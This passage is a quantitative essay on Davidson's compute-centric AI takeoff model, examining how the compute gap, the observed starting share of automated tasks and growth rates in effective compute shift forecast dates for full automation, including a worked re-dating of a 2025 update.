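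Davidson's other main scenarios start at zero too. In his comparison of the FTM with Bio Anchors, he pairs a requirement of 10^33 FLOP with a gap of 3 OOMs, and a requirement of 10^39 FLOP with a gap of 6. AI can then perform the first task at 10^28.5 FLOP in the easier scenario and at 10^30 in the harder one. The default scenario also has its first task at 10^30. The harder scenario's requirement is 3 OOMs higher than the default's, but its gap is 2 OOMs wider, which is just enough to put the first task at the same point. Watching AI learn its first few tasks would therefore not help anyone tell the default and harder scenarios apart, at least until the share had risen far enough to show how steep the curve was.

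Lower requirements change this quickly. Suppose full automation needs only 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, exactly 5 OOMs more than the 2022 run. With a gap of 3, the first task is 4.5 OOMs below T, so the 2022 run falls just short of it and the share is zero. With a gap of 4, the share is

35 × (1.5 − 5/4) = 8.75 percent

With a gap of 5, it is 20 percent. A commenter on *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* who had favoured this requirement described a simulation in which AI automates 4 percent of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32 percent in 2026. In such a simulation, small changes in the gap or in the estimate of today's compute visibly change what AI can do at the start.

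The *Takeoff speeds report* mentions that computers already do a small percentage of software research tasks at the start of each FTM simulation. Davidson was thinking of the arithmetic that programmers leave to calculators and spreadsheets. These tools cost very little compared with a programmer's salary, so the tasks have a small weight, and Davidson found that including them "does not materially affect the results".

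Davidson's comparison supports only a limited conclusion, because it was between a small percentage and none, for tasks that computers took over long ago. Adding those tasks doesn't move today's AI along the curve, but an observed share of 5 percent does. With the default T and G, that share would mean that today's effective compute had already reached 30.6 on the OOM scale, about 6 OOMs more than in July 2022.

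### The share as a limit on random draws

The starting share does affect Davidson's results in one place, his Monte Carlo analysis, which ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs to see how uncertainty about the inputs affects the results. For each run, he drew a full-automation requirement from a distribution based on Bio Anchors, then drew the other parameters, including the gap. If the draw implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy, or more than 5 percent of hardware and software research, he kept the requirement and redrew the other parameters until both shares were within those limits.

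The 1 percent limit puts a ceiling on the gap. At a share of 1 percent, the distance to full automation is 1.47G, so a draw passes only if

G ≤ (T − 24.5) ÷ 1.47

For the default requirement of 36, the ceiling is 7.8 OOMs, and hardly any draws would fail because Davidson's range for the gap ends at about 8. The ceiling falls to 5.8 for a requirement of 33, 4.4 for 31, and 3.4 for 29.5. The limit therefore mainly affects simulations in which full automation is fairly easy, where it removes most of the wide gaps.

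Davidson makes the same kind of argument without the simulations. If full automation needs 10³⁶ FLOP, he writes, the 2022 training run implies a gap of less than 7.5 OOMs. The curve gives nearly the same figure, since the first task would otherwise be within reach of that run:

11.5 ÷ 1.5 = 7.7

Davidson also judged that a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP, 300 times as large as the best at the time, would not be enough for 20 percent of tasks. That gives a looser ceiling of 9 OOMs. AI's limits in 2022 were therefore more informative about the gap than his guess about what the next few OOMs would bring.

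The limit on research can be stricter than the one on the economy. Suppose the curve for research tasks has the same shape and the same gap of 4 OOMs, but each task needs less compute. The distance between 1 and 5 percent on that curve is 0.46 OOMs, a factor of about 2.9. If research tasks need less than about a third of the compute of other tasks, AI will reach 5 percent of research before it reaches 1 percent of the economy, and the draw will fail the research limit first. Davidson thinks research is probably somewhat easier to automate, so this must happen in some of the simulations.

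Together, the two limits reduce the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. The median is 4 before the redrawing because Davidson takes half of his draws from above his best guess and half from below. He also builds in a moderate correlation between the requirement and the gap. For instance, if some tasks can be learned only through compute-intensive training on long projects, full automation will need more compute while the first 20 percent may not, which raises both the requirement and the gap. The correlation already makes wide gaps less common when the requirement is low, and the limits then remove many of the wide gaps that remain.

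The belief that AI could do less than 1 percent of tasks also influenced the shape of the curve. The *Takeoff speeds report* says Davidson's actual best guess was that the distance from 1 to 20 percent is at least as large as the distance from 20 to 100 percent. He rejected this because of cases like T = 30 and G = 4, where equal distances would put 20 percent at 10²⁶ FLOP and 1 percent at 10²², far below the 2022 run. AI would then already have been able to do well over 1 percent of tasks (about 13 percent if the line between the two points is straight), and nothing in its revenue suggested that.

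The curve he chose reduces the problem but does not remove it. For the same T and G, it gives the AI of 2022 a share of about 4 percent, so the Monte Carlo analysis would still reject the draw. For a requirement of 30, the curve permits a gap of at most 3.7 OOMs. Davidson acknowledges the tension and treats it as a reason to think the true gap is below the maximum the curve permits.

When a draw fails, Davidson keeps the requirement and changes the gap. His reason is that Cotra had already adjusted the Bio Anchors distribution for the fact that AI in 2020 was apparently not close to transformative, so redrawing the requirement would count the same evidence twice. The choice still matters, because the opposite one is also reasonable. In his summary of the best arguments for slow progress, Davidson includes the suggestion that forecasters should use the gap to put a floor under the requirement,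 instead of using the requirement to put a ceiling on the gap. On the FTM's curve, a gap of 4 and a share of at most 1 percent in 2022 would require T to be at least

24.5 + 1.47 × 4 = 30.4

With a gap of 8, the floor is 36.3, slightly above Davidson's median. Someone confident that the gap is wide would therefore discard the low requirements and conclude that full automation is a long way off. Davidson's procedure keeps the low requirements and discards the wide gaps, which leaves full automation close and shortens the distance from 20 percent to 100 percent.

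A Monte Carlo analysis that started in late 2026 would need a lower limit on the share as well as an upper one. In 2022, zero was an acceptable answer. Now that AI can do perhaps 1 to 10 percent of tasks, a draw that implies zero is as wrong as one that implies 30 percent. If effective compute has grown by one OOM a year since July 2022, the conservative estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, it has reached about 29. For a requirement of 36, the remaining distance is 7 OOMs, and shares of 1 and 10 percent correspond to gaps of

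7 ÷ 1.47 = 4.8 and 7 ÷ 1.21 = 5.8

Davidson's default gap of 4 is outside this range. It puts the first task at 30, which the largest training runs would not yet have reached. To keep a gap of 4, the forecaster would have to lower the requirement to between 33.9 and 34.9, or argue that effective compute has grown faster than one OOM a year.

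## Turning compute distance into dates

To turn a distance in effective compute into a length of time, a forecaster divides it by the speed at which developers are covering it:

years = OOMs to cover ÷ OOMs gained per year

In the FTM, the speed depends partly on the share of tasks AI can do, so the starting share can affect the dates through both the distance and the speed.

### Years at a constant speed

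Because effective compute is a product, its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of software, hardware and spending. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30 percent a year and hardware and software at 40 percent each, for a total of 110 percent. These are continuous rates, like continuously compounded interest, and a continuous rate of 230 percent multiplies a quantity by ten in a year. The speed is therefore

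110 ÷ 230 = 0.48 OOMs a year

and a distance of 6 OOMs takes about 13 years.

Davidson's estimates for the period after wake-up start somewhat higher. Total spending on chips grows at 22 percent a year, the fraction of the world's chips used in the largest training run grows at about 75 percent, and hardware and software improve at about 23 percent and 31 percent. Together these come to roughly 0.7 OOMs a year. The fraction of chips can't keep rising, and once it stops, the total falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year. Davidson uses an average of 0.5 for a gap of 4 OOMs. Cotra's projections in Bio Anchors were slower, at 0.36 OOMs a year and later 0.26.

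Actual growth has been much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOMs, and Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. This is raw computation, so algorithmic progress comes on top. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is 0.45 OOMs a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) studied the cost of running models instead of training them and arrived at a similar figure, threefold a year or 0.48 OOMs. Taking threefold as the central estimate gives

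0.70 + 0.48 ≈ 1.2 OOMs a year

which means that effective compute grows about fifteenfold each year.

The algorithmic part is less certain. Epoch AI's 95 percent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or 0.72 to 0.26 OOMs a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only a 1.6-fold improvement a year (0.2 OOMs) for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data, an estimate that excludes gains from changing either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, considers tenfold or more possible.

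The highest figure is sixtyfold a year, or 1.76 OOMs, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its estimate measures how fast the training compute needed to match an earlier model's ability falls. Developers who are catching up can copy the leader's methods, so the figure probably overstates how fast algorithms improve for developers trying to do something new.

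The next table converts compute distances into years at three speeds. The first row shows the 1 OOM between starting shares of 1 and 10 percent when the gap stays at 4. The middle speed combines the 0.7 OOMs of training compute with Gundlach's low estimate for algorithms.

| Distance | Years at 0.5 OOMs a year (Davidson's average) | Years at 0.9 (low estimate for 2026) | Years at 1.2 (central estimate for 2026) |
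|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM (a share of 10% instead of 1%) | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Gap of 2 OOMs | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Gap of 4 OOMs | 8.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Gap of 6 OOMs | 12.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

Moving across the whole plausible range of starting shares changes the projected arrival date by about two years at Davidson's speed of 0.5 OOMs a year, and by about ten months at the 2026 speed of 1.2 OOMs a year. The choice of speed has a larger effect. For a gap of 4 OOMs, switching from the slower speed to the faster one brings the date forward by almost five years.

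### How long the current speed can last

The largest training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the compute used in the largest runs has grown about 5-fold a year. If the total stock of chips has grown at the same rate as sales, the largest run's share of that stock has roughly doubled each year.

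That can't continue for long. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the realistic maximum for one training run at about 10 percent of the computation the world's chips could do in a year, for instance by using 30 percent of them for four months. To cross a gap of 6 OOMs in five years, as in the last column of the table, the largest run's share would have to double five times, to 32 times its level at the 20 percent threshold. Once that share reaches its limit, training compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply, at 0.4 OOMs a year, and the total speed falls from 1.2 to about 0.9 OOMs a year.

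For the same reason, short gaps take less time to cross than a constant speed implies. Davidson estimates that a gap of 2 OOMs takes two to three years instead of four if giving the largest run a bigger share of chips covers the first OOM quickly. In an extreme case, one company buys most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and trains a model with 100 times as much compute as any before it, crossing the whole gap in one run. This is possible only if nobody has already scaled up that far.

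Algorithmic improvements might be worth more compute at larger scales. A reviewer of Davidson's report argues this in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* by comparing transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. On the published trend, an LSTM needs about 10 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would need about 1,400 times as much to match one trained with 10³⁶ FLOP. Measurements on smaller runs would then miss about 2 OOMs of progress from this one change of design. The extrapolation covers 12 OOMs, so the exact number means little, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that an algorithmic improvement is worth the same number of OOMs at every scale.

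### Investment and wake-up

The speed changes in the FTM because investment accelerates at wake-up (6 percent of tasks), when Davidson expects companies, investors and governments to recognise how much advanced AI could be worth. With a gap of 4, a starting share of 1 percent is 0.57 OOMs short of wake-up. Covering that distance takes 14 months at 0.5 OOMs a year, or 6 months at 1.2. From a starting share of 5 percent, it takes 12 weeks to reach wake-up at the slower speed and 5 weeks at the faster one.

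Wake-up affects training runs almost immediately, because companies can devote a larger fraction of existing chips to them. It affects research more slowly, raising the growth of human effort in software research only from 20 to 25 percent a year. In the model, each doubling of all the effort ever put into software makes algorithms about 1.25 doublings better, so software growth rises from 25 to 31 percent, a gain of just 0.03 OOMs a year.

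Hardware research has better returns, about 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative spending. But cumulative spending includes decades of earlier budgets, so a few years of larger ones barely change the total. Davidson calculates that if growth in annual spending jumped from 5 to 17 percent, cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10 percent. Moving wake-up a few months earlier therefore has little short-run effect on hardware.

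If the starting share is already above 6 percent, wake-up has happened before the simulation begins, and investment grows at the higher rates from the first time step. Raising the share further, from 7 to 10 percent for example, still shortens the distance by 0.34 OOMs but can't make wake-up any earlier. Raising it from 5 to 7 percent shortens the distance by 0.23 OOMs and also saves the few weeks before wake-up. Crossing 6 percent therefore makes much less difference than its role in the model might suggest.

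The wake-up in investment seems to have happened already, whether or not AI has reached 6 percent. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Davidson's post-wake-up rates for chip spending and hardware imply that the world's computing power grows about 1.6-fold a year, while the measured figure for AI chips is 2.5-fold. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since Davidson's covers all chips and AI chips can grow partly by displacing other kinds, but current growth still seems too fast for the slow period before wake-up.

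A forecaster who starts the FTM in late 2026 with a share of 5 percent should therefore move wake-up to the start of the simulation, or enter investment growth directly. Adding a further acceleration for wake-up to the measured 1.2 OOMs a year would be the opposite error. It would count the investment boom twice, because the measured rate already includes it.

### When AI's research outweighs human research

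Automation feeds back into AI progress through two loops. Better algorithms increase the effective compute of the largest training run, which lets AI do more research tasks. They also let the same chips run more copies of the AI on the tasks it can already do. Hardware research creates similar loops, with a delay while factories make the new chips.

The *Takeoff speeds report* uses a simplified formula to find when these loops begin to matter. Let L be the amount of human research labour, C the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f the fraction of research tasks that AI does. For software,

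research input = L^(1 − f) × C^f

When f is zero, only people count. When it is 1, only AI does. The growth rate of the whole is a weighted average of the two growth rates:

growth of research input = (1 − f) × growth of L + f × growth of C

Davidson assumes C grows by about 100 percent a year, so AI contributes f × 100 percent. He compares this with the 25 percent growth in human effort after wake-up. The two are equal when 25 percent of tasks are automated (f = 0.25).

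Hardware research gives nearly the same result. Machines and equipment that AI can't replace account for 30 percent of the work, so AI contributes only 0.7 × f × 100 percent, but human effort grows more slowly, at 17 percent. The two contributions are equal when f is about 24 percent. For spending on compute, which rises with the size of the economy, AI contributes f × 50 percent and rising investment contributes 22 percent, so the two are equal when f is about 45 percent.

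The 25 percent figure is approximate even within the model. AI also takes over some of the work that people would have done, and counting only the remaining human contribution, (1 − f) × 25 percent, lowers the crossover to 20 percent. But tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest, which raises the crossover. Davidson suggests that about 35 percent is more realistic.

So with a starting share of a few percent, people still drive most of the progress. The next table applies the simple formula to software with Davidson's growth rates.

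| Share of research tasks AI does | Growth of research input per year | OOMs a year from software |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 0.14 |
| 5% | 29% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 33% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.22 |
| 40% | 55% | 0.30 |

The last column shows the rate at which software growth would settle after cumulative effort had caught up. Raising the starting share from 1 to 10 percent adds less than 0.04 OOMs a year to that rate. Even if that difference lasted five years, it would add less than 0.2 OOMs, while the same change in the share shortens the distance by 1 OOM. At these levels, the starting share matters mainly because it sets AI's starting position on the curve.

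The feedback could be stronger than this because the formula uses AI's share of research tasks, which may be higher than its share of tasks across the economy. In one of Davidson's examples, AI does 40 percent of research tasks when it can do 20 percent of the economy's tasks. At the same ratio, AI that can do 5 percent of the economy's tasks would do 10 percent of research tasks.

The compute available to AI researchers may also be growing faster than Davidson assumed. If chip capacity grows by 0.4 OOMs a year and algorithms improve by 0.48, C grows at a continuous rate of about 200 percent a year, and the crossover with 25 percent human growth drops to about 12 percent of research tasks. But human effort may also be growing faster. If it is growing at 50 percent a year, the crossover is back at 25 percent of tasks.

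The feedback becomes much stronger later. Ten years before full automation in Davidson's simulations, hardware and software each double in about three years, for a combined 0.2 OOMs a year, leaving spending aside. Two years before, each doubles in 1.2 years, for a combined 0.5 OOMs a year. One year before, software doubles in 0.2 years and hardware in 0.3, for a combined 2.5 OOMs a year. These are medians taken separately for each quantity, so they don't describe any single simulation, but they show that most of the acceleration comes at the end.

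At the speeds just given, an OOM at the start of the path takes about five years without any growth in spending, and one at the end takes about five months. A larger starting share with the same gap removes an early, slow OOM, while a higher full-automation requirement with the same 20 percent threshold adds a late, fast one. Comparing the share and the gap by their OOMs alone will therefore understate the share's effect on the dates.

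### Davidson's published dates

Davidson's 2023 results rest on what he knew then about growth rates. In his toy model, which leaves out automation, closing the gap of 4 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year takes 8 years from the 20 percent threshold to full automation. In the FTM, the same transition takes 12 years with automation switched off, because the FTM includes delays and bottlenecks that the toy model ignores. With automation switched on, it takes 5 years. The automation feedback cuts the time by a factor of about 2.5.

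Davidson also compared dates from the FTM with dates from Bio Anchors for three combinations of requirement and gap.

| Full-automation requirement | Compute gap | Transformative AI in Bio Anchors | Full automation in the FTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

Full automation is harder to achieve than transformative AI, so the difference between the two models is larger than the gap between their dates. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to help from AI and two years to faster growth in spending, partly offset by factors that slow the FTM down.

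In the FTM, each extra 3 OOMs in the requirement delays full automation by six years, or two years per OOM. The gap also widens as the requirement rises, so AI starts to help at the same effective compute in the hardest case as in the middle one. The delay therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the requirement.

In the Monte Carlo analysis, the median date of full automation is 2043. A tenth of the simulations reach it before 2030, and a fifth don't reach it until after 2070. The median time from 20 percent to full automation is 2.9 years, compared with 5 years in the best-guess run. It is shorter because the filter on starting shares lowers the median gap and because some simulations make research much easier to automate than other work. When Davidson reran the analysis with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP, 5 orders of magnitude lower, the median date moved to 2033 and the time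 between the two thresholds fell to 1.7 years.

These runs assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two and a half years, but researchers have since measured a doubling time of seven and a half months. Davidson estimated in 2023 that assuming faster progress would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

Davidson's sensitivity analysis, which varied one input at a time, ranked the inputs by their effect on the time between the two thresholds:

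1. The full-automation requirement
2. The compute gap
3. How much research speeds up when the number of researchers doubles
4. The returns to software research
5. How much easier research is to automate than other work
6. How much the tasks AI can't do hold back research
7. How far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer

This ranks the inputs by their effect on the length of the transition, and the order could be different for the date of full automation. The ranking also depends on how wide a range Davidson gave each input. An input with a modest effect per OOM can rank first if his range for it spans many OOMs.

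The reviewer who raised the point about transformers considers the gap "probably the most important input" and criticises the method because an input might matter little when the others are at their default values but a great deal when they aren't. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests averaging each input's effect over many values of the others, and testing inputs in pairs. The starting share illustrates the problem because it stays at zero under the default settings.

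### Why a wider gap brings full automation sooner

In the FTM, if the full-automation requirement stays the same, a wider gap brings full automation sooner, even though AI then takes longer to get from 20 percent to 100 percent automation.

The reason is that the wider gap moves the starting line. With the requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP, the curve gives these values:

| Share of tasks | OOMs needed with a gap of 4 | OOMs needed with a gap of 6 |
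|---|---|---|
| 6% (wake-up) | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| 100% | 36.0 | 36.0 |

With the wider gap, every milestone except the last comes earlier. When effective compute reaches 10³² FLOP, AI can do 20 percent of tasks if the gap is narrow and about 43 percent if it is wide. Both cases still have 4 OOMs to go, but with the wide gap, more AI is working on the problem and investment has been higher for longer. Wake-up comes 2.7 OOMs earlier, more than the 2 OOMs added to the gap, because the FTM also stretches the part of the curve below 20 percent.

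In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson reports that shortening the time between the 20 percent threshold and full automation by two years, with the requirement fixed, delays full automation by three years and the 20 percent threshold by five. He concludes that the world would probably avoid full automation before 2060 only if the requirement were high and the gap narrow.

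In the Monte Carlo results, slow transitions tend to go with late dates because the requirement for full automation also varies between simulations. When full automation is easy, it comes early, and there isn't room for a wide gap, so the transition is also short. Slow transitions tend to go with early dates only among simulations with the same requirement.

The result also applies to the starting share. If the requirement and today's effective compute stay fixed, raising the share from 1 to 10 percent widens the gap and brings the 20 percent threshold about 0.9 OOMs closer. At 0.5 OOMs a year, the threshold would come 1.8 years sooner. Davidson's figures imply that full automation moves about three fifths as much as the threshold, so it would come roughly 1.1 years sooner. At 1.2 OOMs a year, the threshold would come nine months sooner and full automation about five months sooner. This is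 a rough guide because Davidson's ratio comes from experiments with other settings, but it suggests that a forecaster who keeps the requirement fixed should still move the date about half as much as one who keeps the gap fixed.

### Whether this holds outside the model

For people who don't accept the rest of his framework, Davidson's post offers the lesson that a slower transition means an earlier date, for a given difficulty of full automation. The FTM supports this only when the gap changes and every other input stays the same. In the real world, whatever makes the transition slow might also delay full automation.

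A transition can be long because the distance is large or because progress is slow. If the 20 percent threshold is easy to reach, the distance is large and AI starts helping early. If progress slows after 20 percent, the transition is just as long, but full automation comes later. Davidson lists several possible causes of slow progress, including the difficulty of expanding chip production, the years it takes to train new researchers, and a deliberate slowdown out of caution. He also acknowledges that delays in putting AI to work, which the FTM leaves out, would slow the transition and postpone full automation.

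Some causes could both widen the gap and slow progress across it. Suppose AI quickly learns office tasks with plenty of examples but gets stuck on tasks with little data. The gap is wide because the last tasks are much harder than the first. But if research depends on those last tasks, automating the easy ones won't speed it up much. In Davidson's best guess, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks could multiply output by up to eight. Under a stronger bottleneck (a value of −1 instead of −0.5 for the parameter that controls it), the same formula gives a maximum of four. Investors might also lose patience when progress stalled, whereas investment in the FTM keeps growing after wake-up until it reaches a ceiling.

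In Davidson's defence, he says his result assumes that the difficulty of full automation stays fixed, and changing one input at a time is meant to isolate that input's effect. His Monte Carlo analysis also includes correlations, for example between the requirement and the growth of investment. But the correlations he describes as most important don't link a wide gap to stronger bottlenecks, which is the link that could reverse the result.

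There is also some evidence that early usefulness brings forward the money for larger training runs. AI that can do perhaps 1 to 10 percent of tasks has already attracted enormous investment, and Anthropic's compute spending has risen about ninetyfold since 2023. This evidence is less informative about whether AI that can do 20 or 40 percent of research tasks will speed up the remaining research as much as the FTM assumes.

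The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size. A forecaster who widens the gap because early tasks have turned out to be easy can reasonably expect full automation sooner. But if the reason is that the last tasks look unusually hard to automate, the forecaster should also raise the requirement for full automation or strengthen the bottleneck, and either change could cancel the speedup.

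## A worked example: re-dating Davidson's forecast from an observed share

In early 2025, a forecaster updated the FTM by estimating what AI could already do and deriving the full-automation requirement from that estimate. This change and faster growth in compute moved the projected date of full automation from 2040 to late 2028. Some of the update's predictions can now be compared with events.

### From a share of 2.5 percent to a lower requirement

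The update's author judged that the AI of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate between 1 and 10 percent of the tasks in AI research and development (R&D), and chose 2.5 percent as the central estimate. The main evidence was RE-Bench, a test of research engineering from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Given similar time, the best models of late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers working for four hours, at roughly a tenth of the cost, but people improved more when given longer. RE-Bench doesn't measure a share of tasks, so the 2.5 percent is a judgement. As a rough check, the author calculated that a share of 1 percent would make AI worth about $500 a month to a researcher earning $500,000 a year, and thought researchers would probably pay more than that.

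The second input is the effective compute behind those models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and threefold algorithmic progress a year since 2022 raises its effective compute to about 5 × 10²⁶. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so the author guessed them from prices and got an effective compute of about 10²⁷ for o1 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The update uses 10²⁷. This figure is measured relative to the algorithms of 2022, not 2020, but the choice of year doesn't affect the remaining gap.

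The author kept Davidson's gap of 4 OOMs between 20 and 100 percent automation and added 2 OOMs between 1 and 20 percent, for a total distance of 6 OOMs. The distance from 2.5 percent is a little shorter, and the author arrived at a full-automation requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with Davidson's 10³⁶.

The FTM's own curve gives a somewhat higher figure. With a gap of 4 and a share of 2.5 percent,

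(1.5 − 2.5/35) × 4 = 5.7 OOMs

Adding this to 27 gives 32.7, or about 5 × 10³² FLOP. The update's lower figure is close to what we get by assuming that each doubling of the share between 1 and 20 percent takes the same number of OOMs. The difference of 0.4 OOMs amounts to about five months at the growth rate the author used. But entering 2 × 10³² into the FTM without changing its curve makes the simulation reach wake-up in 2024, because on that curve an AI trained with 10²⁷ FLOP can already do about 6 percent of the economy's tasks.

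### How much each change moved the date

The update's other change was to raise annual growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold, the original setting in the interactive FTM, to about twelvefold. The higher figure combines Epoch AI's estimates of fourfold annual growth in training compute and threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency. The update's description of this as five times faster is based on the ratio of the two annual multipliers. In orders of magnitude, growth rises from 0.40 to 1.08 a year, which is 2.7 times faster.

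To get threefold algorithmic progress out of the FTM, the author left the returns to software research at 1.25 and set the research inputs to grow 2.4-fold a year:

2.4^1.25 ≈ 3

The author also made the fraction of the world's chips used for training grow 2.5-fold a year, up from about 1.5-fold.

| Settings | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
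| Observed share only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Faster growth alone saves about five years and the observed share alone saves eight, but together they save only about eleven. The savings overlap because faster growth saves less time when there is less distance to cover. The share saves another six years if it is applied after the growth change, while growth saves another three if it is applied after the share. The author attributes about half of the total to growth, but by these figures growth accounts for three to five of the eleven years, so the observed share matters more.

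If growth stayed at twelvefold a year, lowering the requirement by 3.7 OOMs would bring the date forward by only 3.4 years, not six. The likely reason for the difference is that one training run can use at most 10 percent of the world's chips, so growth slows at that limit while a high requirement is still many OOMs away.

### Replacing a starting share of zero

With Davidson's original requirement of 10³⁶, the first task is at 10³⁰, so AI at 10²⁷ has a share of zero and is 9 OOMs from full automation. Any positive share means that AI has passed the first task, which is 6 OOMs from full automation when the gap is 4. So the requirement falls by 3 OOMs as soon as the share is above zero. Raising the share from just above zero to 2.5 percent lowers the requirement by another 0.3 OOMs, and the update's different spacing of the early tasks accounts for the remaining 0.4.

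The exact share therefore matters much less than whether it is above zero. The author says that the results are "somewhat robust" to the starting share, and we can test this by changing only the share. The next table uses the FTM's curve, a gap of 4, effective compute of 10²⁷ at the end of 2024, and constant twelvefold growth. It leaves out the automation feedback, so its dates are later than the update's.

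| Share in 2024 | OOMs to full automation | Requirement (FLOP) | Date at constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 6.0 | 9 × 10³² | Mid-2030 |
| 1% | 5.9 | 8 × 10³² | Mid-2030 |
| 2.5% | 5.7 | 5 × 10³² | Spring 2030 |
| 5% | 5.4 | 3 × 10³² | Early 2030 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 7 × 10³¹ | Mid-2029 |
| 15% | 4.4 | 3 × 10³¹ | Early 2029 |

The date moves by 11 months across the author's whole range of shares, from 1 to 10 percent, so the claim of robustness holds, at least for this curve. The author also warns that a share of 0.25 percent or 15 percent would change the predictions substantially. The dates for those two shares are only 17 months apart on the FTM's curve, but two and a half years apart if each doubling of the share takes the same compute.

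The result is much less robust to the decision to lower the requirement. An observed share of 2.5 percent is also compatible with the original 10³⁶ if the gap is wider:

9 ÷ (1.5 − 2.5/35) = 6.3 OOMs

This is well within the range of 1 to 8 that Davidson considers plausible. Full automation would still be 9 OOMs away and, at twelvefold growth, would arrive in early 2033, about three years later than in the table. The update keeps the gap and changes the requirement, whereas Davidson did the reverse in his Monte Carlo analysis. The 2024 evidence favours neither approach, since RE-Bench scores don't indicate how hard the last tasks will be.

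### Dating the whole economy from a share of research tasks

The 2.5 percent is a share of AI R&D tasks, but the update uses it to estimate the requirement for automating all tasks. If AI R&D is easier to automate than other work, the projected date for full automation is too early.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects that when AI can do 20 percent of the economy's tasks, it will be able to do 20 percent of AI R&D tasks on a conservative guess and 40 percent on a somewhat aggressive one. In the conservative case, the two shares are equal and the update needs no correction. In the aggressive case, suppose the curve for research has the same shape as the economy's, but every task needs less compute. On a curve with a gap of 4, the points for 20 and 40 percent are 1.1 OOMs apart, so research tasks need about a fourteenth of the compute. The compute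 required for the whole economy then rises from 5 × 10³² to about 7 × 10³³ FLOP.

At twelvefold growth, the extra distance takes about 13 months. It could take much less, because AI would by then be doing all the research. The author found that fully automating R&D in the FTM raises effective compute by 6 to 7 OOMs within a year, and at that speed 1.1 OOMs takes about two months. The correction would also be small if AI's share of research tasks were twice its share of the economy's tasks whenever both shares are low. A research share of 2.5 percent would then mean 1.25 percent of the economy's tasks, which adds only 0.14 OOMs.

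The mistake has a larger effect on the starting point. If research tasks need a fourteenth of the compute, AI that can do 2.5 percent of them is still 6.9 OOMs from automating the whole economy. At that distance, AI has not reached the first task on the economy's curve, so the economy's starting share in 2024 would be zero.

### The aggressive and conservative scenarios

The author also worked out three scenarios in spreadsheets because the interactive model was hard to adjust finely. The spreadsheets leave out AI's help with research until about a year before full automation, then add a large speed-up.

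| | Conservative | Central | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI R&D tasks in 2024 | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| OOMs from 1% to 100% | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Yearly growth in training compute | Slows from 4-fold to 1.5-fold | Slows from 4-fold to 2.5-fold | Stays at current rate |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.5-fold | Slows from 3-fold to about 2.25-fold | Stays at 3-fold |
| Full automation | 2035 or 2036 | 2027 or 2028 | End of 2026 |

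We can learn little about the effect of the starting share from the ten years between the outer scenarios, because all the inputs change at once. On the FTM's curve, the central scenario begins 5.7 OOMs from full automation. Raising the share to 10 percent shortens that distance to 4.9 OOMs. Keeping the share fixed and narrowing the gap in proportion to the change from 6 OOMs to 4.5 shortens it to 4.3. Making both changes shortens it to 3.6. In the conservative scenario, lowering the share to 1 percent adds just 0.2 OOMs, while widening the gap adds 1.9.

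A narrower gap brings full automation closer here, unlike in Davidson's comparison, because the scenarios don't hold the requirement fixed.

Growth also matters more than the share. If growth stayed at twelvefold a year, the conservative scenario would cover its 8 OOMs by 2032, so the assumed slowdown adds another three or four years. Even with those extra years, at least 3 of the 8 OOMs must come from the final speed-up, when AI does the research. Ordinary algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold a year adds only about 2 OOMs by 2035, and the author allows 3 OOMs of growth in training compute after GPT-4. The aggressive scenario also needs the speed-up, because two years of twelvefold growth cover only 2.2 of its 3.6 OOMs.

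### Kokotajlo's settings

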